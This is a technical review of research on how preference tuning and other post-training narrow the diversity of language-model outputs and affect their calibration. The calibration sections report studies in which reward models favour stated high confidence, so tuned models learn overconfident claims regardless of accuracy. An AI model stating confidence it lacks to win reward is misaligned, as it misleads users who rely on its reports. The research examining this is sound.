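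Literary prizes have become an informal test of AI fiction. The Free Press (2026) reported on a dispute over suspected AI writing in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose readers and judges had chosen five regional winners from 7,806 entries. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) mentions similar accusations against other published fiction. An accusation doesn't establish who wrote a story. Even a confirmed case would show only that a model, perhaps with a person choosing and editing its drafts, can produce one story that impresses a jury. It wouldn't show whether the model's other drafts had different plots.

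### Range across many pieces

The evidence against preference tuning is strongest for creative range. In the Tulu 3 poems described earlier, DPO halved semantic diversity under ordinary prompting, though asking for several poems at once recovered nearly all of the loss. In Olmo 3's stories, SFT caused most of the narrowing. Preference tuning can therefore reduce range on its own, but how much of the total reduction it causes depends on the model and the training data.

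Earlier work often blamed the loss of diversity entirely on RLHF. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its Chat version. Each model generated 100 fictional customers and their reviews of a coffee machine. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 types in a popular personality test. The Chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, covered six of the types and were nearly all women. Their reviews were almost uniformly enthusiastic, which would make them useless for finding out what customers dislike.

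Mohammadi also had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity in wording between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for Chat. On a prompt about the head of a startup, the average entropy over the five most likely next tokens was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for Chat.

The paper defines creativity as diversity of wording and meaning, so its title claims more than the experiments measured. Describing a computer scientist's life in 200 different ways isn't obviously creative, and nobody rated the quality or originality of the texts. The difference between the two models can't be attributed to RLHF alone, and the same is true of Lake and colleagues' comparison of them.

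Fortier and colleagues found that a base model can be as repetitive as a tuned one if the prompt resembles an assistant's reply. They asked three base models to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help", it compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. Time was the extreme case. For four other topics, the most common image appeared in 16 to 56 per cent of completions. Tuned models may therefore be less varied partly because they always write as an assistant.

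The narrowing extends beyond wording to the genres of stories. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, asked tuned models to write ten stories for each of 100 prompts. The stories by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct covered about two of nine genres per prompt on average. The average embedding distance between its stories was 42 per cent of the distance between human stories, and the figure for Gemma 2 9B was almost the same.

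They then trained the Llama base model further on novels and added back different amounts of the weight change that had turned the original base model into an assistant. Adding more of this change produced stories that followed the prompt better and were more often complete, but were also more alike. With 60 per cent of the change added back, the stories were more varied than the original assistant's, but only 11 per cent had a proper ending, down from 73 per cent.

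Further reinforcement learning eased this trade-off by rewarding each group of stories for covering different genres, tones, styles and names, provided that the stories met a quality threshold. The embedding distance rose to 76 per cent of the human figure, and 98.5 per cent of the stories were complete. Human raters gave the stories 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for diversity, while a competing method scored 4.0 and 2.8. This suggests that training can improve diversity and quality together if the reward covers both.

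Similar suggestions from a model can also make people's own writing more alike. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with a tuned model's help were less varied in meaning than those written with a base model's help.

It is harder to establish whether the problem is growing. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts were 100 open-ended requests from real users and a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. They measured the distance in embedding space between answers to the same prompt from models that different companies released around the same time. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just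 above 0.32 on the users' requests. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 reanalyses with different selections of models.

Patel and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign that models are becoming less creative, but they took one answer per prompt from each model, so the study can't show whether any single model's range has shrunk. Two models could also give similar answers that are both more original than those of their predecessors. Longer lists may explain the larger fall. Each embedding represented a model's whole list of uses for an object, and if newer models write longer lists, the lists will overlap more even when the individual ideas are no less varied. The comparison included no base models, so it can't show whether preference tuning caused the convergence.

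## Comparison with the variety of human answers

Most of the experiments described so far compare a tuned model with its base model or an earlier checkpoint. Others compare models with people or with the models' training data. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion, because a tuned model may be less varied than its base model but still more varied than the people it is meant to imitate.

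### Limits of the base model as a yardstick

Some of a base model's variety is noise. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, dropped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model from both tasks because at least 70 per cent of its answers were invalid. Because a base model imitates web pages, books and code, even its sensible answers may not vary in the same way as people's answers to a direct question.

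Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only in tuned form, so outside researchers can compare these models with people but not with their base versions.

The comparison depends on whether the standard is one person or many. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who names the best car of 2023 will probably name the same one if asked again, while a crowd will name many. An assistant that always recommends the same car is about as consistent as an individual and much less varied than a population. A buyer may want that consistency, but a researcher simulating survey respondents needs answers as varied as the population's.

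A model's answers could vary less than people's for several reasons, including its pretraining data and sampling settings. Attributing any of the difference to preference tuning requires comparing the model with a checkpoint from just before that stage.

### Simulated populations

Murthy and colleagues tested ten open models in five pairs and compared all of them with people. One model in each pair had gone through preference tuning, and its partner generally had not.

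In the first task, each model named the colour it associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The model played 150 different people, each answering twice, as human participants had done in an earlier study. The repeated answers help to separate real differences between people from noise. If people have stable but different associations, each person's two answers will be closer together than the answers of two different people, but if everyone guesses from the same vague idea, they will be about equally far apart. The score is the gap between the difference across people and the difference within one person, divided by √2. For example, if one person's choices are 10 units apart on a scale of perceived colour and different people's choices are 38 apart, the score is 28/√2, or about 20. The printed formula takes the absolute gap for each person before averaging, which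 would leave some noise in the score.

The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of a word. Among people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

Murthy and colleagues varied the simulated people by raising the temperature or by putting different text before the question. This text was a description of a person, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, or a Wikipedia sentence with its words shuffled. No model came near the human score of 15.82 on colours. Preference-tuned models scored 0.495 lower than the others on average, a statistically clear difference but only about 3 per cent of the human score, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. On the concept task, preference-tuned models scored 0.079 lower.

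When the researchers changed the temperature, the preference-tuned Gemma model was no less varied than its partner on colours. The Gemma pair also departed from the general pattern on concepts, where a few models without preference tuning reached the human level of variety. Most models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. Two simulated people agreed on the similarity questions no more often than two real people did, but the clustering method rarely found more than one concept, so much of the models' variation was unstructured.

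The model pairs don't cleanly isolate the effect of preference tuning. Mistral-Instruct and its partner Zephyr share a base model, but different teams fine-tuned them. OpenChat, which counts as a model without preference tuning, had already been through a form of reinforcement learning. The Tulu pair is better matched, but the version without preference tuning gave too many invalid answers on colours, so the pair can be compared only on concepts. Because the Llama 2 base model was excluded, the remaining pairs all test tuning on judgements by AI models rather than people. The paper concludes that tuned models are less diverse than "their base or instruction fine-tuned counterparts", but no base model remained in either comparison.

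### How often two answers coincide

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han use a simpler measure, the collision ratio:

R = (chance that two model answers coincide) / (chance that two human answers coincide)

Suppose people split evenly between yes and no, so two people chosen at random agree half the time. A model that answers yes 90 per cent of the time agrees with itself with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so R, the ratio of the two agreement rates, is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. An R above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and an R below 1 means they are more varied. An R of 1 doesn't mean the model's answers match people's, because R is also 1 if 60 per cent of people say yes and the model answers yes 40 per cent of the time.

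The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question, and they compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. They also compared the models' Python programs with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs' syntax trees were instead of whether the programs matched exactly. The table gives median ratios before any further training, except in the last column.

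| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | Code | Code after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Three of the four models were clearly too uniform on every survey. On code, both Qwen models were more varied than people, but this may again be due to the noise problem. Only 43 per cent of the smaller Qwen model's programs and 14 per cent of the larger one's were valid Python, compared with at least 95 per cent for the Gemma models. The comparison excludes invalid programs but doesn't check whether the valid ones solve the problem, whereas the human programs had all passed the judges' tests. The models' settings also weren't matched, because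 the larger Qwen model reasoned before answering by default and the smaller one didn't.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before returning to 0.99. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared the models with respondents whose answers they had kept out of training. But those respondents answered the same questions, so the test doesn't show that the models would match human variety on new ones.

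### Why successful imitation restores variety

A theorem in the same paper explains the convergence. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C is the chance that two answers coincide and KL is the forward form, which averages over the human answers. The proof has two steps. C depends only on the distribution of pairs of answers, so the two values of C can't differ by more than those distributions do. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits that difference in terms of the KL divergence.

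SFT on human answers trains a model to minimise this divergence, so a model that imitates people well enough must also match their variety. If the divergence is 0.01 and two people agree half the time, two model answers must agree between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. But once the divergence reaches 1, the bound allows any level of variety. The divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees little about essays or stories unless the imitation is extremely close.

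The theorem also doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause of reduced variety, because it concerns a model trained to reproduce a target. The optimum for RLHF and DPO may be narrower than the range of human answers, however much preference data developers collect. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this and ran no experiments with preference tuning. Their models had also been through post-training before the study began, so the ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 can't be attributed to any one stage of training.

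*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, does include base models. It scored Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on how well they predicted the distribution of people's answers. The instruction-tuned versions did best where people largely agreed, and their advantage shrank as human answers became more diverse. The base models showed the opposite pattern, as did versions fine-tuned to model human behaviour. Post-training thus seems to improve predictions where people agree and worsen them where they don't, though this comparison again measures all stages of post-training together.

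### Commercial assistants and human writers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 tuned models, including commercial ones, on 1,100 prompts that should invite different answers. They wrote 100 themselves and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1, and the benchmark's classifier counted the functionally different answers. The table gives results for seven of the models.

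| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Utility measures both variety and quality. A reward model rates each answer, and repeats score zero. Each answer in the sequence has 80 per cent of the weight of the one before, because the user may have stopped asking. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, so the commercial models could have scored low even if their individual answers were excellent. The smallest Llama model gave the most different answers but had lower utility than most of the larger ones, so many of its answers must have been poor.

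Smaller models were generally more varied than larger ones from the same family, although the 405-billion-parameter Llama model was more varied than the 70-billion one. The study included no base versions, so it can't show whether tuning reduces variety more in larger models or whether the difference would exist without tuning.

To provide a human comparison, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The eight writers belonged to one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more. They also knew what the benchmark was for, which might have encouraged unusual answers. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave less varied answers than the writers when sampled independently. When the researchers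 kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models roughly matched the writers' variety. As in the experiments with lists, the models could produce a wider range of answers than they gave by default.

### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, the embeddings of one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models. Combining several assistants may therefore add less variety than people expect.

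Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, distinct answers would be. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of randomly paired responses, but those pairs usually concern different subjects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among the pairs with different ideas, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

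The remaining excess shows that models often repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people, since some people answering the same request would also share an idea. The river metaphor appeared in 90 per cent of the 43 models' answers about time, but it is also among the oldest that humans have used for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts as a baseline, but abandoned the attempt because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

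Newer models still seem to lack variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, and metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request from a pool of 25 models and found that they came from about eight models. The number would be one if each model had a completely distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if a model's identity made no difference. Eight is some way from both, and without a comparable group of human writers it isn't clear what number would be worrying.

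Neither study can show that preference tuning caused the similarity, because models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages or from each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list tests on models without instruction tuning as future work.

### Models and their training data

Comparing models with their training data avoids the need to recruit people. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from the data and compared the models' continuations with the next two to four tokens in the data. Few openings occur often enough to measure the variety of what follows each one, so Wu and Farnia used a version of the Vendi score that measures the variety of openings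 and continuations together, then removes the part due to the openings.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, plain sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, most probable token each time | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Even with plain sampling, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, continuations from Pythia and GPT-Neo were 8 to 12 per cent less varied than the training data. Both are base models, so preference tuning can't be the cause. Researchers comparing a tuned assistant with its pretraining data would have to subtract this gap before attributing the remaining difference to tuning.

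Skobelev and colleagues' analysis suggests one way such a gap could arise. Suppose the true split between two continuations is 50–50, and training on a limited sample gives one model a 60–40 split and another a 40–60 split. The models are right on average, but two samples from either one match 52 per cent of the time instead of 50. Errors of this kind always reduce variety, although a model that starts with overly even probabilities can produce too much variety instead. Nobody has shown that this explains Wu and Farnia's result. Continuations of two to four tokens are also too short to show whether a base model's whole stories are less varied than those in its training data.

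## Effects on calibration

When a model gives several different answers to the same factual question, the variation is a sign that it may be wrong. Tuning that makes answers more uniform can remove that sign, so reducing diversity can also worsen calibration. However, a model can become less diverse and stay calibrated, because its token probabilities or wording can also indicate uncertainty.

### Measuring the error

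A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 20 points, and the model is overconfident. Researchers usually sort answers into about ten groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

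The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. If the same model gives another 100 answers with 60 per cent confidence and 55 are right, the second gap is 5 points and the ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. For example, a model that attaches 70 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

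This distinction determines whether rescaling a model's confidence scores will help. If a model is 99 per cent confident in answers that are right 80 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent confident in answers that are right half the time, it is overconfident but still more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right, so rescaling fixes the scores. If the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, rescaling cannot separate them.

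Confidence can mean the probability of an answer token, the confidence a model states in words, or the share of repeated samples that agree. Studies often mix these up. If an assistant always answers "probably" when a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, its stated confidence is about right, but 100 per cent of its samples agree and the probability of the token "probably" is close to 100 per cent.

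### The probability of an answer token

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration significantly worse.

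RLHF versions of these models looked miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. That temperature lowers a 99 per cent probability on a two-option question to 86 per cent. RLHF seems mostly to have exaggerated the models' confidence while leaving the ranking of their probabilities usable.

The best-known evidence is a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and clearly less so afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The chart compares one model at only two points, so it can't show how much each stage of post-training contributed to the change.

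In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA 7B's calibration generally worsened during supervised fine-tuning, before RLHF. They fine-tuned the base model on equal numbers of examples from either Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Calibration worsened more with Alpaca, which they suspect is because its answers are less varied, and with each further pass through the data. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model produced no significant further rise in expected calibration error (ECE).

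This supports the view that fine-tuning data is responsible for the deterioration in calibration, but it's weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their fine-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the deterioration. Their RLHF run also started from the kind of model that fine-tuning had damaged most.

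He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, found more harm from the preference stage. They first dealt with a problem of format. A base model may continue a question with something other than a letter, so the probability of a letter combines two things:

P(letter) = P(the reply starts with a letter) × P(this letter, given that it does)

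If a model is 60 per cent likely to answer with a letter and 90 per cent sure which letter is right, that letter's probability is 54 per cent, and the model looks unsure only because it doesn't always follow the format. Worked examples in the prompt largely solved this problem for base models but barely helped the tuned models, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, which were overconfident at every size, with or without examples.

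He et al. tracked the confidence of two models during training. LLaMA 7B became steadily more confident during both SFT and PPO. Mistral 7B's confidence didn't change during SFT, then rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral 7B was the only tuned model they tested that kept its base model's calibration.

They also trained LLaMA 7B on an artificial task, picking the option that contained a given word. Runs that taught only the answer format left calibration on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, close to the base model's. Runs that taught which option to choose made the model overconfident on MMLU, and using DPO to teach the choice worsened calibration most. Because the task was unrelated to subjects such as law or physics, this suggests that the models learned to be decisive in general, although the experiment covers only one small model.

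### Why rewards push probabilities to extremes

Newer work attributes the difference between SFT and reward-based training to their objectives. Suppose a model has to say whether an answer is right, and among questions it can't tell apart, 70 per cent of the answers are right. SFT on the true labels has its lowest loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent. A reward of 1 for each correct verdict instead favours saying "yes" every time, because "yes" is more likely to be correct. With a KL penalty weighted by β = 0.1 and a reference model evenly split between "yes" and "no", the RLHF optimum still gives "yes" a probability of 98 per cent.

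In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument for PPO and GRPO and a related one for DPO, whose loss depends on how much the preferred answer has gained in probability relative to the rejected one, not on how often either should appear. They trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data, and only SFT made its confidence more reliable. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment tests what further training does to a tuned model.

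*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a milder contrast. GRPO models were on average 3 per cent more accurate than SFT models but showed little or no improvement in calibration. SFT reduced ECE to about 7 per cent on commonsense questions and 4 per cent on content moderation. The GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the SFT models didn't, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

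### Confidence stated in words

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced overconfident statements to the reward model. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 than to the one with 0 to 3, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. A model trained with such a reward learns to state high confidence regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct.

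Hedged wording also lowers reward. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a public reward model gave plain answers an average of 4.03, answers with words expressing certainty 0.82, and answers with words expressing doubt −1.86. Although the reward model scored plain answers above emphatic ones, people relied on both almost equally often (86 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively), so a plain answer already comes across as confident. Even when sampled at the maximum temperature, language models used words of certainty more often than words of doubt.

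Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on answers with high and low confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states 90 per cent confidence, an answer half a point above average gains 0.4 and one half a point below average loses 0.4. Both corrections rely on the reward model's scores and don't require the correct answers.

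The paper concludes that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but its results are mixed. PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B, and most of the changes for Mistral 7B were smaller than 0.02. Changes in accuracy explain much of the change in ECE. On GSM8K with step-by-step answers, PPO raised the Llama model's accuracy from 54.8 to 73.9 per cent and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 98.5 per cent before PPO and 99.6 per cent after. In that case, ECE fell because the model made fewer mistakes while its confidence barely changed.

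The corrections reduced ECE. On commonsense questions answered directly, the second lowered the Llama model's ECE from 0.173 after ordinary PPO to 0.046. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.582 to 0.584, so the model stated lower confidence but its scores were hardly better at distinguishing correct answers from errors. The correction's formula may partly explain this. The adjustment is zero at a stated confidence of 50 per cent and changes linearly on either side, so a model does best by stating full confidence when it expects an above-average reward and zero confidence when it expects a below-average one, even if an intermediate figure such as 70 per cent would be accurate.

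### Agreement between repeated samples

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured confidence in a way that works for open questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. For maths they extracted the final result, and elsewhere another language model usually did the grouping. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, its confidence is 70 per cent, and it is calibrated if the largest group is right on 70 per cent of the questions with that confidence.

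Developers don't train base models for this kind of calibration, since the training objective concerns individual tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it emerges anyway because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its training loss. Suppose that, for each of a set of questions, a model's largest group holds 70 per cent of its answers, but that group is right on only 60 per cent of the questions. Lowering the probability of every answer in the group until the total is 60 per cent would reduce the average training loss per question by about 0.02. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

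The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, which theory only partly supports. The adjustment also has to be easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is fixed. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, though it doesn't need to identify the right answer.

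Base models should therefore be calibrated when they answer immediately, but not necessarily when they reason first, because a model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Tuned models are not guaranteed to be calibrated if their training used a different objective. To check these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions.

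| Style of answer | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| A word or phrase | Nearly all well calibrated | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| A full sentence | Nearly all well calibrated | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Step by step (maths) | Underconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on harder problems |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated on short answers, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

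Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The add-ons did worst on step-by-step answers and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model, where the original models were also poorly calibrated. The test covered 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, so it supports the mechanism but does not prove it.

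Base models that reason step by step are underconfident partly because of how underconfidence is defined. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's attempts at each problem are right and the mistakes scatter over many different numbers. The most common answer is then right nearly every time but makes up only 60 per cent of the samples, a gap of about 40 points. This gap appears only when the majority answer is used, since a single attempt is right 60 per cent of the time, which matches the level of agreement.

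### Which stage breaks calibration

Nakkiran et al. conclude that reinforcement learning during instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration, but this is broader than their evidence because the released instruct models had been through several kinds of training. They compared training stages only once, using Mistral 7B, an SFT model built from it, and the same SFT model after DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. He et al. had found the same pattern for token probabilities in this family, so the evidence that DPO harms calibration covers two kinds of confidence but only one family of models.

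SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, so on this theory it should preserve calibration, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made calibration worse. Repeated training on a small dataset could explain this. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers stop pretraining before the loss on new text starts to rise. Zhu and colleagues made three passes over a small set of examples, and calibration worsened with further passes. SFT also teaches a model to match the answers in its dataset. If another model wrote all those answers with equal confidence, a model that imitated them perfectly would not give calibrated answers about the world.

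The conversational format and benchmark scoring may add to the problem, and neither effect depends on human preferences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. It also cites the argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.3 on average, so training for high scores encourages guessing.

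### What uniform answers do to calibration

When confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, less diverse answers mean higher confidence. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has 100 per cent agreement, so it is calibrated only if it is always right. If it is right on 70 per cent of questions, its confidence is 30 points too high, the largest average overconfidence possible at that accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it has the same confidence on every question.

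Only variety of meaning matters for calibration. A model that repeats one wrong answer in 50 different wordings is as overconfident as one that repeats it word for word. More accurate models also have less room to be overconfident. The Olmo 3 Think model, which solved about 93 per cent of GSM8K problems, could be overconfident by at most about 7 percentage points on average, however uniform its answers were. On a set where it solved half the problems, the limit would be 50 points.

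Less variety can improve calibration. If a base model reasons step by step and its majority answer is nearly always right, tuning that concentrates more samples on that answer brings the rate of agreement among samples closer to the model's accuracy. Tuning harms calibration when it also concentrates samples on wrong answers.

Token probabilities can preserve a ranking of questions by the model's confidence even when sampled answers no longer reveal it. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99 per cent on one question and 99.99 per cent on another. Fifty samples will often be unanimous on both. If each question has two options, a temperature of 2.5 would turn those probabilities into 86 and 98 per cent. A user who sees only the answers can't recover the difference without drawing many more samples.

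### Repairs by rescaling

Much of the damage to calibration in released models seems to be to the scale of their confidence scores. Xie and colleagues measured five tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. For tasks with longer answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Average ECE was high, between 0.11 and 0.26, but average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, so the scores still separated right from wrong answers fairly well.

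A single temperature is a good first correction for miscalibration, but the best value differs between tasks. He et al. tried to fit a temperature for each task from five labelled examples, and on some tasks the result was worse than no adjustment. Fitting the temperature to match the tuned model's probabilities to those of its base model worked better. For Llama 2 Chat 70B, this was the only method they tested that improved calibration on every task. It requires access to a well-calibrated base model, which outside users of commercial assistants don't have. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model as a reference.

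In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token. They report calibration improvements of 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the temperature and the model together.

Rescaling a model's confidence scores can't help if they no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Its judgements had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Agreement among the model's samples was still informative, and giving more weight to groups of samples that agreed raised accuracy from 40.7 to 42.2 per cent. Tuning may not be the cause of the poor ranking, because the model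 was very small and sampled at a temperature of 1.5, and the experiment had no base model for comparison. However, *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO-style training weakens the ranking, and changes the training objective to prevent this.

### Repairs by further training

Further training can improve both scale and ranking. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT after reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. For maths and trivia, the training examples were the model's own correct solutions. Training on these raised GSM8K accuracy from 92.5 to 94.6 per cent, whereas training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

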